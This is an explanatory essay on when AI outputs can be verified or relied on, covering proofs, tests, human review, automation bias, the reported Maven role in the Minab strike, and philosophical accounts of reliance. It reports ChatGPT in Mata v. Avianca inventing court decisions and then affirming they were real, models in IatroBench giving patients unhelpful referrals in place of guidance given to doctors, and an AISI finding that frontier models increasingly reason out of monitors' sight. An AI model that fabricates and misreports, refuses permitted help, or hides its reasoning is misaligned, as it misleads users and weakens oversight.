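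A software library can be proven never to crash and still be useless, as an image decoder would be if it returned a blank picture for every file. A proof that a dosing program never exceeds the maximum daily dose would be valuable to a hospital, but the program could still give a patient the wrong dose within that limit. To prove that the dose is right, someone would have to define exactly what "right" means for that patient, and for most high-stakes judgements nobody knows how to write such a definition.

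In Anthropic's own tests, a model found many more bugs when it was told which rule the code had to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on an experiment with 21 known logic bugs, which are cases where software breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 tried to show by informal argument that the code always obeyed its rules. It found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rule. When the model instead reviewed the code as an agent, being told the rule raised the number it found from 11 to 20.

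Part of that gain came from hindsight, because the researchers knew which rule the code had broken, and supplying it also showed the model where to look. Models are also getting better at inferring the rules themselves. With the review method and no hints, the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 bugs. Some of the older bugs were probably in the models' training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recognised when asked about them.

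In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point from experience at a company that verifies software. They think letting a model do the whole job is an excellent way to find bugs but does not establish that the code is correct. If one model reads the code, writes a specification from it and proves that the two agree, a mistake in the code can end up in the specification as well. Even a careful human specification may leave things out because, as Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, designers cannot foresee everything that happens once people start using a program.

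AI outputs are easier to check in mathematics. For the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, experts had to confirm that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and relied on no hidden assumptions, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. This is far less work than reading the proof. Software can sometimes even check the statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a program matched the statement Claude had proved to the one already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. No such library exists for what makes a diagnosis or a benefits decision correct.

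### Tests and expert checks

A test covers less than a proof, but it can settle a single claim. In the experiment with 21 bugs, the model had to submit an input that exposed the bug. A grading program ran the input on the software before and after the repair and counted the bug as found if the results differed, so the grade did not depend on the model's account of the bug.

Without such a test, an expert has to check the output. Anthropic also searches for security flaws through a programme called Project Glasswing. In October 2026 the company said it had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, because it had too few people to check the rest. It sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to software maintainers who had asked for everything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Daniel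 Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and analysed 34, of which 19 described no vulnerability. This is only one project, and Anthropic puts its overall rate of true findings at 94.2%, though the security researcher Patrick Garrity questions that figure.

Having an expert check an AI's output saves work only if checking is much quicker than starting from scratch. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and three to check an AI draft. If one draft in five is so bad that she has to write her own, she needs an average of five hours per brief. If half are that bad, she needs eight. If half are that bad and a proper check takes six hours, she needs eleven, so she would do better to ignore the drafts, though she may be tempted to check less carefully instead.

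With some judgements, checking means doing the work again. A second radiologist who reads a mammogram properly takes about as long as the first.

### Recommendations with no answer key

People have to make many decisions before anyone could know the right answer, and some decisions never have one. For such cases, Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose examining a single recommendation by asking the model a series of related questions and recording whether its choice changes. The result, which they call a reliance certificate, is meant to estimate "epistemic warrant", the range of circumstances in which the recommendation has support.

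Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model picks the laptop. There are four tiers of tests:

- T0 repeats the question in the same words.
- T1 asks for the same decision in another form, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- T2 narrows the question, for example to engineering students.
- T3 broadens or shifts it, for example to high-school students.

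A recommendation gets No Warrant if the model's preference first changes at T0 or T1, Conditional Warrant if it first changes at T2, Basic Warrant if it first changes at T3, and Strong Warrant if it never changes. A single change is enough to fail a tier, which makes T0 strict. T0 had ten repetitions in the study, so a model that gave its usual answer 95% of the time would have a 60% chance of passing.

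Vardi and Sedoc could not score the certificates against correct answers, so they looked for patterns that a good measure should produce. They put 100 everyday questions to seven models and 63 people, with about 21 people answering each question. People tended to agree on the recommendations that had stronger certificates. For six models, the correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. For the smallest Llama model, it was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance.

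They also used 40 questions whose level of warrant experts had set or reviewed in advance. For all six models tested, the average certificate rose with the experts' level, though the trend was not statistically significant for one model. The share of certificates that matched the experts' level exactly ranged from 30% for GPT-4.1 nano to 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For 30 of the questions, the experts had also named the better option, and the models chose that option every time their certificate was above No Warrant. This is the closest the study came to testing correctness, and the result is encouraging, but 30 questions is a small sample.

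The certificate can also reveal uncertainty that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. Two models reported 100% confidence when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but both changed their answer when the researchers repeated or rephrased the question.

A stable answer can still be wrong. A model that learned an outdated treatment guideline may recommend the old drug no matter how a doctor words the question. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model could receive Strong Warrant for everything it recommends. They suggest first testing a model on varied questions to see whether its certificates vary too. An answer that people agree with can also be wrong, because a model trained on human writing can pick up a mistake that most people make.

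Another limit is that the study used only eight narrower versions of each question. Even if those eight were a random sample of all the reasonable ones, a recommendation that held up in all of them could still fail in up to 31% of the rest, at 95% confidence. Another language model wrote the versions, and it may have left out the one that matters, such as one in which the patient is pregnant.

A certificate is most useful when the answer changes. If a model recommends a drug for most patients but changes its recommendation for those with kidney disease, the doctor knows to test for kidney disease before acting. Vardi and Sedoc say that the certificate should be only one input to a decision, and that the same result might justify acting when the stakes are low but call for more checks when they are high. None of their published examples involves a grave decision about one person, so we don't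 yet know how well the method works in a clinic or a court.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

When no proof or test is possible, organisations usually ask a person to review the output. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything or rejects everything does only one of these.

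As a system gets more accurate, its reviewer has to be much more selective about overruling it to improve the results. Suppose a program is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers introduces 45 errors, so she has to correct at least 45 of the program's 100 mistakes to break even. If the program improves to 990 right answers, a reviewer who wrongly overrules only 1% of them introduces about ten errors, so she has to correct all ten of the program's mistakes to break even.

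Results from older systems fit this arithmetic. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and worsen it when the AI was better. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are a poor guide to how often today's models outperform people. If the pattern has held, human review will lower accuracy on more tasks now that models are better.

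Accuracy counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who introduces ten harmless errors but stops one fatal overdose has done her job, yet a hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that she made the results worse. It would do better to ask her to look only for mistakes that could cause serious harm.

Developers often have a system explain its outputs to help reviewers, but this can backfire. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models in 2025. Sources people could check and inconsistencies they could notice did help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A link to the judgment is therefore more useful to a lawyer than a paragraph on why it applies.

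People can also reject good advice, as many chatbot users did in the study by Bean and colleagues. The MASAI trial had a more favourable result for people working with AI, though it did not test the AI alone. None of these studies used a model as strong as those of late 2026, so a hospital that plans to have its staff use a current model should run its own test of how well they work together.

### Automation bias and loss of practice

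Automation bias can affect diligent reviewers, and in the mammogram experiment it affected even very experienced radiologists. A reader who sees the suggested rating first may look for signs that fit it, and find some. Careful checking also seldom catches a mistake when the system is good. If a program is wrong once in 500 cases and a reviewer sees 40 a day, she encounters about one mistake every two and a half weeks, and she may never find out if she misses it.

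One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own opinion before she sees the program's. The two judgements are then less likely to share a mistake, and a disagreement shows where to look again. But this takes as long as doing the work without the program, so organisations that bought the program to save time are unlikely to do it for every case. They could reserve it for the cases with the highest stakes. They could also mix in past cases in which they know the program was wrong, and count how many the reviewers miss to estimate *f*, the share of errors that the review lets through.

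Reviewers can also lose the skill that review depends on. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. If using the AI did cause it, a hospital could not count on the same doctors to notice what the AI misses.

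Good machine checks may have a similar drawback. In TPR's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, says a mathematician traditionally checks a paper by following every line, and should end up with a deep understanding of why the result is true. He trusts the computer's check of the Riemann proof but does not yet understand the proof. Mathematicians can study it at leisure, but a doctor who stops working through diagnoses may not notice what she has lost until the system fails.

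### What a reviewer needs

Reviewing an output adds protection when the reviewer has evidence from outside the system that produced it. A doctor who reads only a program's summary of a patient's notes can judge whether the summary is coherent, but she has to open the notes or talk to the patient to find out whether it left something out. A second program is a poor substitute for that check if it works from the same summary.

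The reviewer also needs enough time to use that evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Lumbroso gives the example of coding agents that ask the user to approve a command when the user has no realistic way to work out what it will do. The user can click "approve" without understanding the command, and the record will still show that a person approved it. Some laws require human oversight of AI systems, but requiring a reviewer doesn't give that person the time or knowledge to check the output.

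Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse. If she has to justify every refusal to a manager but never an approval, she will learn to approve. But freedom to overrule can also do harm. Lumbroso cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges given the same risk score used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers analysed many cases together.

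Lumbroso recommends recording, for every important choice, what would have changed it. If a reviewer writes "I approved this dose because the kidney test was normal", a colleague can check the test and knows that an abnormal result should have led to a different dose. The colleague could not check anything if the note were only "I reviewed the dose and agree". The proposal is sensible, but most of the evidence for it comes from Lumbroso's own projects, which he offers as illustrations, not as proof that it improves decisions.

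### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US air strikes hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. According to a Bloomberg investigation cited by the newspaper, Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the strikes.

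The AI was part of the US company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders choose targets and plan strikes. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* summarises what officials told Bloomberg. The school stood on land that a naval unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had once occupied. Although the school was almost a decade old, the site was still classified as military when it was entered into Maven, which recommended it as a target for the first day. The officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which oversaw the attack, had relied too much on the system.

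These are press accounts of what unnamed officials said, and the US government has not confirmed them. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, although other officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), but AI's role remains officially unresolved.

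David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI. His account and Bloomberg's could both be true, although NDTV presents them as different stories, because an officer can make the final decision and still rely on a recommendation that nobody has checked. Palantir's statement could also be true, since software can process a wrong record exactly as designed.

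If the reported account is right, having more people review Maven's recommendation would not have helped unless they looked beyond the old classification, which marked the school as a military site. A recent image of the school, examined by someone who knew what to look for, would have been a better check than another approval. Press reports also mention ignored warnings. If there were any, somebody had the necessary evidence but could neither stop the strike nor reach someone with the authority to do so. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing when its staff last compared the classification with a current image, and how it handled any objections.

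## Whether it matters how an output was produced

When nobody can check an output in time, the remaining evidence is about the system that produced it, and most of that is its record of past results. Some philosophers and scientists think a good record is not enough, because a judgement should also come from the right kind of process, and they doubt that language models have one. Two groups of academics argued about process in *Nature* in 2026, although their question was whether AI is intelligent.

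### The exchange in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence. They reason that nobody looks inside a colleague's head to confirm that she understands her work. Instead, they write, "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and they say the same applies to machines.

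Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence in an argument by Chen and colleagues. The first is ordinary conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two. They did not count false statements against the models, because people have false memories and biases too.

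In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Herrnstein and Loveland reported in 1964 that pigeons they had trained to pick out photographs with people in them could then sort photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that a pigeon can reason flexibly about anything else.

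Another critic, Vannacci (2026), argues in *AI and the human mind* that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict text, and he thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without supposing that they understand.

That argument is weak, because an explanation at one level doesn't exclude another. Switching circuits fully explain what a calculator displays, but it is still true that the calculator adds. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors on the other side, told Johnson that nobody understands why such capable systems succeed. A doctor who knows only that a model predicts text can't tell how often it will misread a scan.

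The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case in a comment under the Daily Nous article. He starts from the lookup-table machine and argues that anyone inferring intelligence from behaviour should also use everything else they know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree, but she needs to do more than glance once she learns that many people are making convincing imitation fruit.

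### Intelligence and reliance

As with the Turing test, a hospital can choose a program without settling whether it is intelligent. Accountants rely on pocket calculators, which even Chen and colleagues say lack general intelligence.

Maudlin's argument applies to reliance because it affects how much anyone can conclude from a test. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can probably also remember a client's instructions and notice when a question makes no sense, although the exam tests neither. Examiners can leave these abilities out because people who pass usually have them. A language model that passes may lack them, so the same mark justifies fewer conclusions about it.

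In *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Tech Policy Press), a commentator recommends saying only that a model that passes a law exam behaves as if it knows the law. A client mainly needs to know whether it will still behave that way in her case.

### The seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest statement of the process view. They divide judgement into seven stages and claim that people and language models differ at every one.

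| Fault line | How people judge | How language models work, on this view |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | They start from perception and social experience | They start from text |
| Parsing | They take in a situation | They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words |
| Experience | They use memories, learned concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and people | They use statistical associations |
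| Motivation | Emotions and goals guide them | They have no aims of their own |
| Causality | They reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | They depend on correlations |
| Metacognition | They notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | They can't monitor themselves and must always produce an output |
| Value | They have something at stake and answer for mistakes | They have nothing at stake |

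Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one. Because this procedure distinguishes continuations only by likelihood, not by truth, they consider false statements a normal result of the method.

Some researchers use the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so that the user feels she knows something that nobody has assessed. A search engine returns documents that the reader has to compare, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent answer that hides any disagreement between sources.

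Their most surprising claim is that epistemia "persists even when systems are factually accurate", because the harm lies in skipping the evaluation. They distinguish it from automation bias because they think a language model, which has no beliefs to revise, is not the kind of source that could deserve trust.

Taken literally, this claim would rule out too much. Everyone who relies on something does so without evaluating it themselves, including the patient who takes a doctor's word. This is reasonable if somebody else has evaluated it and keeps the evaluation up to date.

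A narrower version of the claim is convincing. Suppose every doctor in a town accepts a program's drug recommendations, which are all correct this year, and stops reading the journals. If new research next year shows that one of the drugs is dangerous, the doctors may not notice that the program still recommends it. This year's error rate would not reflect that risk.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think the comparison behind it is unfair, because it sets a person with colleagues, records, instruments and institutions that catch mistakes against a model with none of these. People working alone also mistake correlations for causes and express too much confidence, and they do better when others review their work. A telescope doesn't perceive anything, but astronomers can gain knowledge with it because they know how to control and question its results.

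Cabitza and Colombo would therefore judge the whole practice of using a model, including who verifies its output and who can contest it. This comparison is fairer, but it isn't always more favourable to the model, because a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at night has no colleague to review the answer.

### How models and people rated news sites

Loru, Nudo and colleagues, including Quattrociocchi, reported the main experiment behind epistemia in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025). They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with those of NewsGuard, which rates news sites against fixed editorial standards.

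The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on the reliable ones: Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected 35% of them and GPT-4o mini 32%. They were also more likely to reject a reliable site if it leaned right. Loru and colleagues think this reflects associations in the training text, such as extremist language appearing alongside misinformation, rather than a partisan preference.

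The researchers then withheld the homepages and gave the models only the web addresses. Gemini's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by false alarms and missed cases, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, while GPT-4o mini's fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. The models could evidently rate many outlets without reading their homepages, probably by using information about them from their training text.

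To compare criteria, the team had 50 Italian-speaking adults and a group of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at a homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covered 27 Italian sites.

Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put ownership transparency in their top three, while people seldom chose it and often ranked it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Despite these differences in their stated criteria, people and agents largely agreed on which sites were unreliable, so the differences were not visible in those verdicts. They disagreed about the other sites, and the agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable.

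This supports the process view less than it first appears to. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's, so the experiment did not compare sound human judgement with an imitation of it. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that professional fact-checkers look at who owns a site, so in that respect the agents' stated criteria were closer to expert practice than the people's. The comparison of criteria did not include NewsGuard's own raters, with whom the models had agreed.

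The agents also ranked the criteria before seeing any of a site's content, so the ranking doesn't show what later determined their verdicts. Loru and colleagues explain a ranking that puts accuracy first as careful reasoning in people but as word associations in agents, without having observed either process directly.

This study is poor evidence about who would have withheld judgement if allowed to, because every person and agent in it had to finish by choosing "reliable" or "unreliable". Yet in their reply to Chen and colleagues, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite it as evidence that people often withheld firm judgement when evidence was thin, while models gave confident answers.

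### Claims that 2026 has overtaken

The process view makes several flat claims about what language models can't do. The one most clearly refuted is that they lack "any genuine reasoning". In the *Nature* dispute, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's early mathematical proofs as rapid search through known techniques, noted that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure, and wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. But the Riemann hypothesis, proved with Claude in November 2026, was one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and the proof runs to millions of lines.

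Someone could still call that proof a recombination of known techniques, but we could no longer use that label to predict what models fail to do. The proof shows what a model can achieve when a checker rejects its mistakes. It gives little evidence of how reliable the model's judgements are without a checker.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also wrote that models "lack metacognition entirely" and can't decline to judge. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are better calibrated. They also found that these models are better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones on simulated airline tasks, though not on GAIA's research questions. Models therefore have some ability to monitor themselves, but it varies by task, so a buyer has to measure it for each one.

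Deployed systems can also abstain. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes AVA-AI, which answers professionals' questions from a collection of reports. The system declined 40% to 70% of questions when the collection held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the collection grew to more than 4,000. Early users took the refusals as a sign that the system was weak, although it was declining because it had too little evidence.

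The claim about causes is harder to settle. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar causal relationships. Chen and colleagues reply that having a model of the world requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and that testers can ask for such predictions.

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains why neither side can easily prove its case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence, which the news-site experiment can illustrate:

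- Behavioural: researchers change an outlet's name, leave its articles alone and see if the rating changes.
- Representational: they look for information about the outlet's reputation in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working.
- Mechanistic: they alter that information inside the model and see if the rating changes.

The third level gives the strongest evidence about how a model reaches a result, but it is scarce. For agents, evidence from the second and third levels is mostly absent. Confident claims that models have or lack causal understanding therefore go beyond the evidence.

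The fault lines about motivation and value concern whether anyone has a stake in the answer and can be held responsible for it, so they could not be refuted by a test score. Having a stake and being responsible are more relevant to who should make the decision than to how often the answer is right.

### Past agreement and unfamiliar cases

Even so, the process view is partly right, because two raters who agree on past cases for different reasons may disagree when the cases change.

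Suppose a reader judges news sites by their articles and is right 94% of the time. A program that judges them by reputation correctly judges 96% of sites whose owners haven't changed, but only 10% of sites that have recently changed hands. If 2% of the test sites have recently changed hands, the program also scores 94%. During a wave of takeovers, that share rises to 30%. The reader is still right 94% of the time, but the program is right only 70% of the time.

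The first test could not have distinguished the two. Someone who knew that the program used reputation could have predicted the failure, and being able to predict failures is the best reason to care about how a system works. But a tester could also have found this failure by collecting sites that had changed owners and scoring the program on them separately.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "evaluating only the product of generation is a category error", but the tests they recommend all examine outputs. The tests check whether a system expresses uncertainty when it should, whether its conclusions respond to changes in causes, whether it still performs well when familiar correlations break, and whether it abstains when nobody could know the answer. These are good tests, and an engineer could run them while rejecting the whole theory of fault lines. Knowing how a system produces its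 outputs helps most in deciding which unusual cases to test.

### Computational reliabilism

The main opposing view is that a user can be justified in believing a system's output without knowing how the system produced it. It starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of epistemic opacity, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the parts of it that matter to whether its results are right. A process can be opaque to a doctor but less so to the engineer who built it, and some AI systems are opaque to everyone.

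*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) gives the example of KIARA, a project to develop a remotely controlled rescue robot. A police officer might send the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory, where AI helps it recognise objects and open doors. Hundreds of developers may have written parts of its software, and the officer can't check their work.

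Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 as an answer to this problem. It adapts an older theory of knowledge, process reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In the older theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that the person must be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of such reasons:

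- Verification and validation: engineers check that the software does what they designed it to do, and compare its results with the world.
- Robustness analysis: they vary the conditions and see if the results hold.
- A history of successes and failures: users look at how the system and others like it have performed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the method and data suit the task.

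A doctor can use all four indicators without following the model's calculations, but the evidence they provide is never final. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability comes in degrees, that no single indicator secures it in every setting, and that an indicator can weaken as standards change. For example, a published test can leak into training text, and a history of success is weaker evidence once the developer has replaced the model.

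Any such theory has to specify which process counts, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. In the takeover example, "rating news sites" was a reliable process when few sites had changed hands, but "rating sites with new owners" never was. A user can rely on an output without a perfect solution to this problem, but she has to know which description fits her case, and for that the system's inner workings can matter again.

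### The user's reasoning and the moral stakes

Schmidt and Blatt find two flaws in the original theory. The first is that it assigns reliability to the computer alone, although a belief also depends on what a person does with the result. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a new user may feel certain that there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious.

Suppose the robot reports "door, 100%" a hundred times, and is right in 79 of the 80 reports it makes in clear air and 10 of the 20 it makes in smoke. A new user who believes every report is right 89% of the time, while an experienced user who believes only the clear-air reports is right about 99% of the time. A certificate that gave a single reliability figure for the robot would misstate how often at least one of these users is right.

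The second flaw is that the original theory doesn't specify how often a process must be right to count as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt think this threshold depends on the moral stakes and the kind of mistake, as the one in the reliance formula does. They apply this both to whether the officer is justified in believing the report and to whether he should act on it.

Most users can't assess the four sources of evidence themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt propose that independent certifiers do it, as they already do for lifts and medicines. The officer then needs good reason to trust the certifier, who must have tested the robot with officers like him. Schmidt and Blatt also note that standard robustness tests may not cover deliberate attacks. They doubt that evidence of reliability can always replace an explanation, and think some sensitive uses may require both.

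### AI output as one reason among others

A user with good evidence that a system is reliable still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. One view is that she should ignore it, because if the system is right more often than she is, mixing her opinion with its answer may only make the result worse. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) calls this view AI preemptionism, because the output replaces the user's own reasons.

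Lange rejects it for three reasons. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, so users may assume it already accounts for everything they know. If the system also controls what information they see, they may never find out it has gone wrong. And a doctor who abandons her own reasoning in favour of a verdict given without reasons has no grounds of her own.

He prefers to treat the output as one reason among others. In practice, his account tells users to defer to a system of proven superiority unless one of four conditions holds:

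1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. Suppose a program reports that an X-ray shows no fracture, and such reports are right 99% of the time. The doctor notices a symptom that is 20 times as common in patients with a fracture as in those without. If the symptom gives her information the program didn't have, the odds against a fracture fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, and the report is only 83% likely to be right. If the 99% already reflects the symptom, the report is still 99% likely to be right, and she would be counting the symptom twice if she lowered that figure.

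She may be able to tell which is true by checking what the program received. If it received only the image, the symptom is probably new information. If it had the full notes, the program's opacity becomes a practical problem, because she may not be able to tell how much weight it gave the symptom.

When none of the four conditions holds, users should do the same under Lange's account as under preemptionism, but they must also stay alert to the exceptions. Lange thinks this will help experts keep their skills. That is plausible, but a doctor who finds an exception once a year may stop looking, as reviewers of accurate systems tend to do.

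Lange expected few systems of the time to qualify for deference. He thought some narrow medical imaging programs came close, because developers had tested them in clinics and doctors could question odd results. More capable models don't automatically meet his standard, which also requires continuing checks and a way for users to notice when one of the exceptions applies.

### Whether AI should be more transparent than people

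Human reasoning is opaque too. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) describes a dispute over whether calls for transparent AI impose a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many proposed rules hold AI to a higher standard than people, and a higher one than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied that there may be a double standard, but the higher standard is appropriate for AI.

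The argument for holding people and AI to the same standard is that people's explanations are often unreliable, and Volokh suspects this is true of judges. If a judge may have thought of her stated reasons after reaching her decision, it is odd to reject a program because it can't give a more reliable explanation.

The case for a higher standard is strongest where some reasons for a decision are forbidden. Ross discusses an argument by Robbins that opaque AI should not make morally sensitive decisions, because nobody could be sure that its decisions did not depend on improper considerations. A bank must not refuse a loan because of the applicant's race, even if the prediction behind the refusal is accurate. Removing race from the data may not help, since a program can combine details such as postcode and university into a substitute for it.

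Testers can sometimes find such a consideration without opening the system. In an experiment that Karnatak and colleagues describe, Wilson and Caliskan took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions and changed only the applicants' names. The three AI models they tested, across nine occupations, favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of comparisons by race. The models ranked white men's names above Black men's in all 27 comparisons between those groups.

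Nobody could run that experiment on a human recruiter, who would notice the same résumé coming back under another name. This suggests a different double standard, in which AI has to pass more tests than people because it is much easier to test. But such tests can reveal only the considerations that somebody thinks to vary, so they don't fully answer Robbins.

Ross compares AI with human experts. A patient would need years of training to follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but he can reasonably defer to her without it. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy, so they can reasonably use an opaque system if they have another way to establish that it is trustworthy.

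The comparison is imperfect because a second cardiologist can follow the first one's reasoning, whereas the most complex AI models may be opaque even to their developers. The reasoning that models write out before answering might have partly made up for this, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Deciding whether to rely on such models therefore has to depend more on tests and outcomes than it does for experts, whose colleagues can scrutinize their reasoning.

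### Three conditions at the moment of use

Karnatak and colleagues ask what a generative AI system must provide when someone is about to rely on a particular output. Assuming that the system is accurate enough, they add three conditions, and doing well on one can't make up for failing another:

- Epistemic humility: the system communicates the limits of its competence in a way the user can act on.
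- Epistemic access: the user can inspect the evidence for an output, question it and contest it.
- Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system doesn't discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

They illustrate humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case in which two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said they were. A test that scored only first answers would have missed this second failure. The lawyers still had a duty to look the decisions up, and the court sanctioned them.

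Magesh and colleagues studied three legal research tools that link their answers to sources. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, depending on the tool. Some answers cited a real case that did not support the claim. A lawyer has to read the case to catch this error, which takes longer than checking whether a case exists.

The third condition covers failures that the other accounts largely leave out. IatroBench, a 2026 benchmark, presented the same clinical facts as either a patient's question or a doctor's. Across five models, the doctor's version received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed instructions for safely reducing a drug dose, while a patient with the same problem got a suggestion to see a professional. A doctor may be able to use the instructions more safely, which can justify a difference, but the referral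 was useless to the people in the benchmark's scenarios, who could not get ordinary care or had already tried.

The accounts disagree most clearly about opaque systems.

| Account | What the user needs | Whether an opaque system can qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | A process that weighs evidence, monitors its errors and answers for them | Only as an aid to human judgement |
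| Computational reliabilism | Good evidence that the process is usually right | Yes |
| Schmidt and Blatt | The same evidence for this kind of user, at a threshold that fits the stakes | Yes, though some uses may also need an explanation |
| Lange | Proven superiority in the area, and none of the four exceptions | Yes, if users can detect the exceptions |
| Karnatak and colleagues | Accuracy, humility, access and resistance to injustice | Only if users can still inspect the evidence and contest the output |

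The mammography program in the MASAI trial is a hard case for the last row. Radiologists can't find out why it gave a particular score, so on a strict reading it fails the access condition. But the trial tested the program together with its users, which is better evidence than an explanation would be. Karnatak and colleagues designed their conditions mainly for systems that generate text, and they let the exact thresholds depend on context, so they could accept the trial as a reason to require less access.

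A lawyer with an AI-written brief has no comparable study to rely on. Each brief contains a different argument, and nobody has tracked the outcomes of thousands of similar ones, so she needs access to the evidence.

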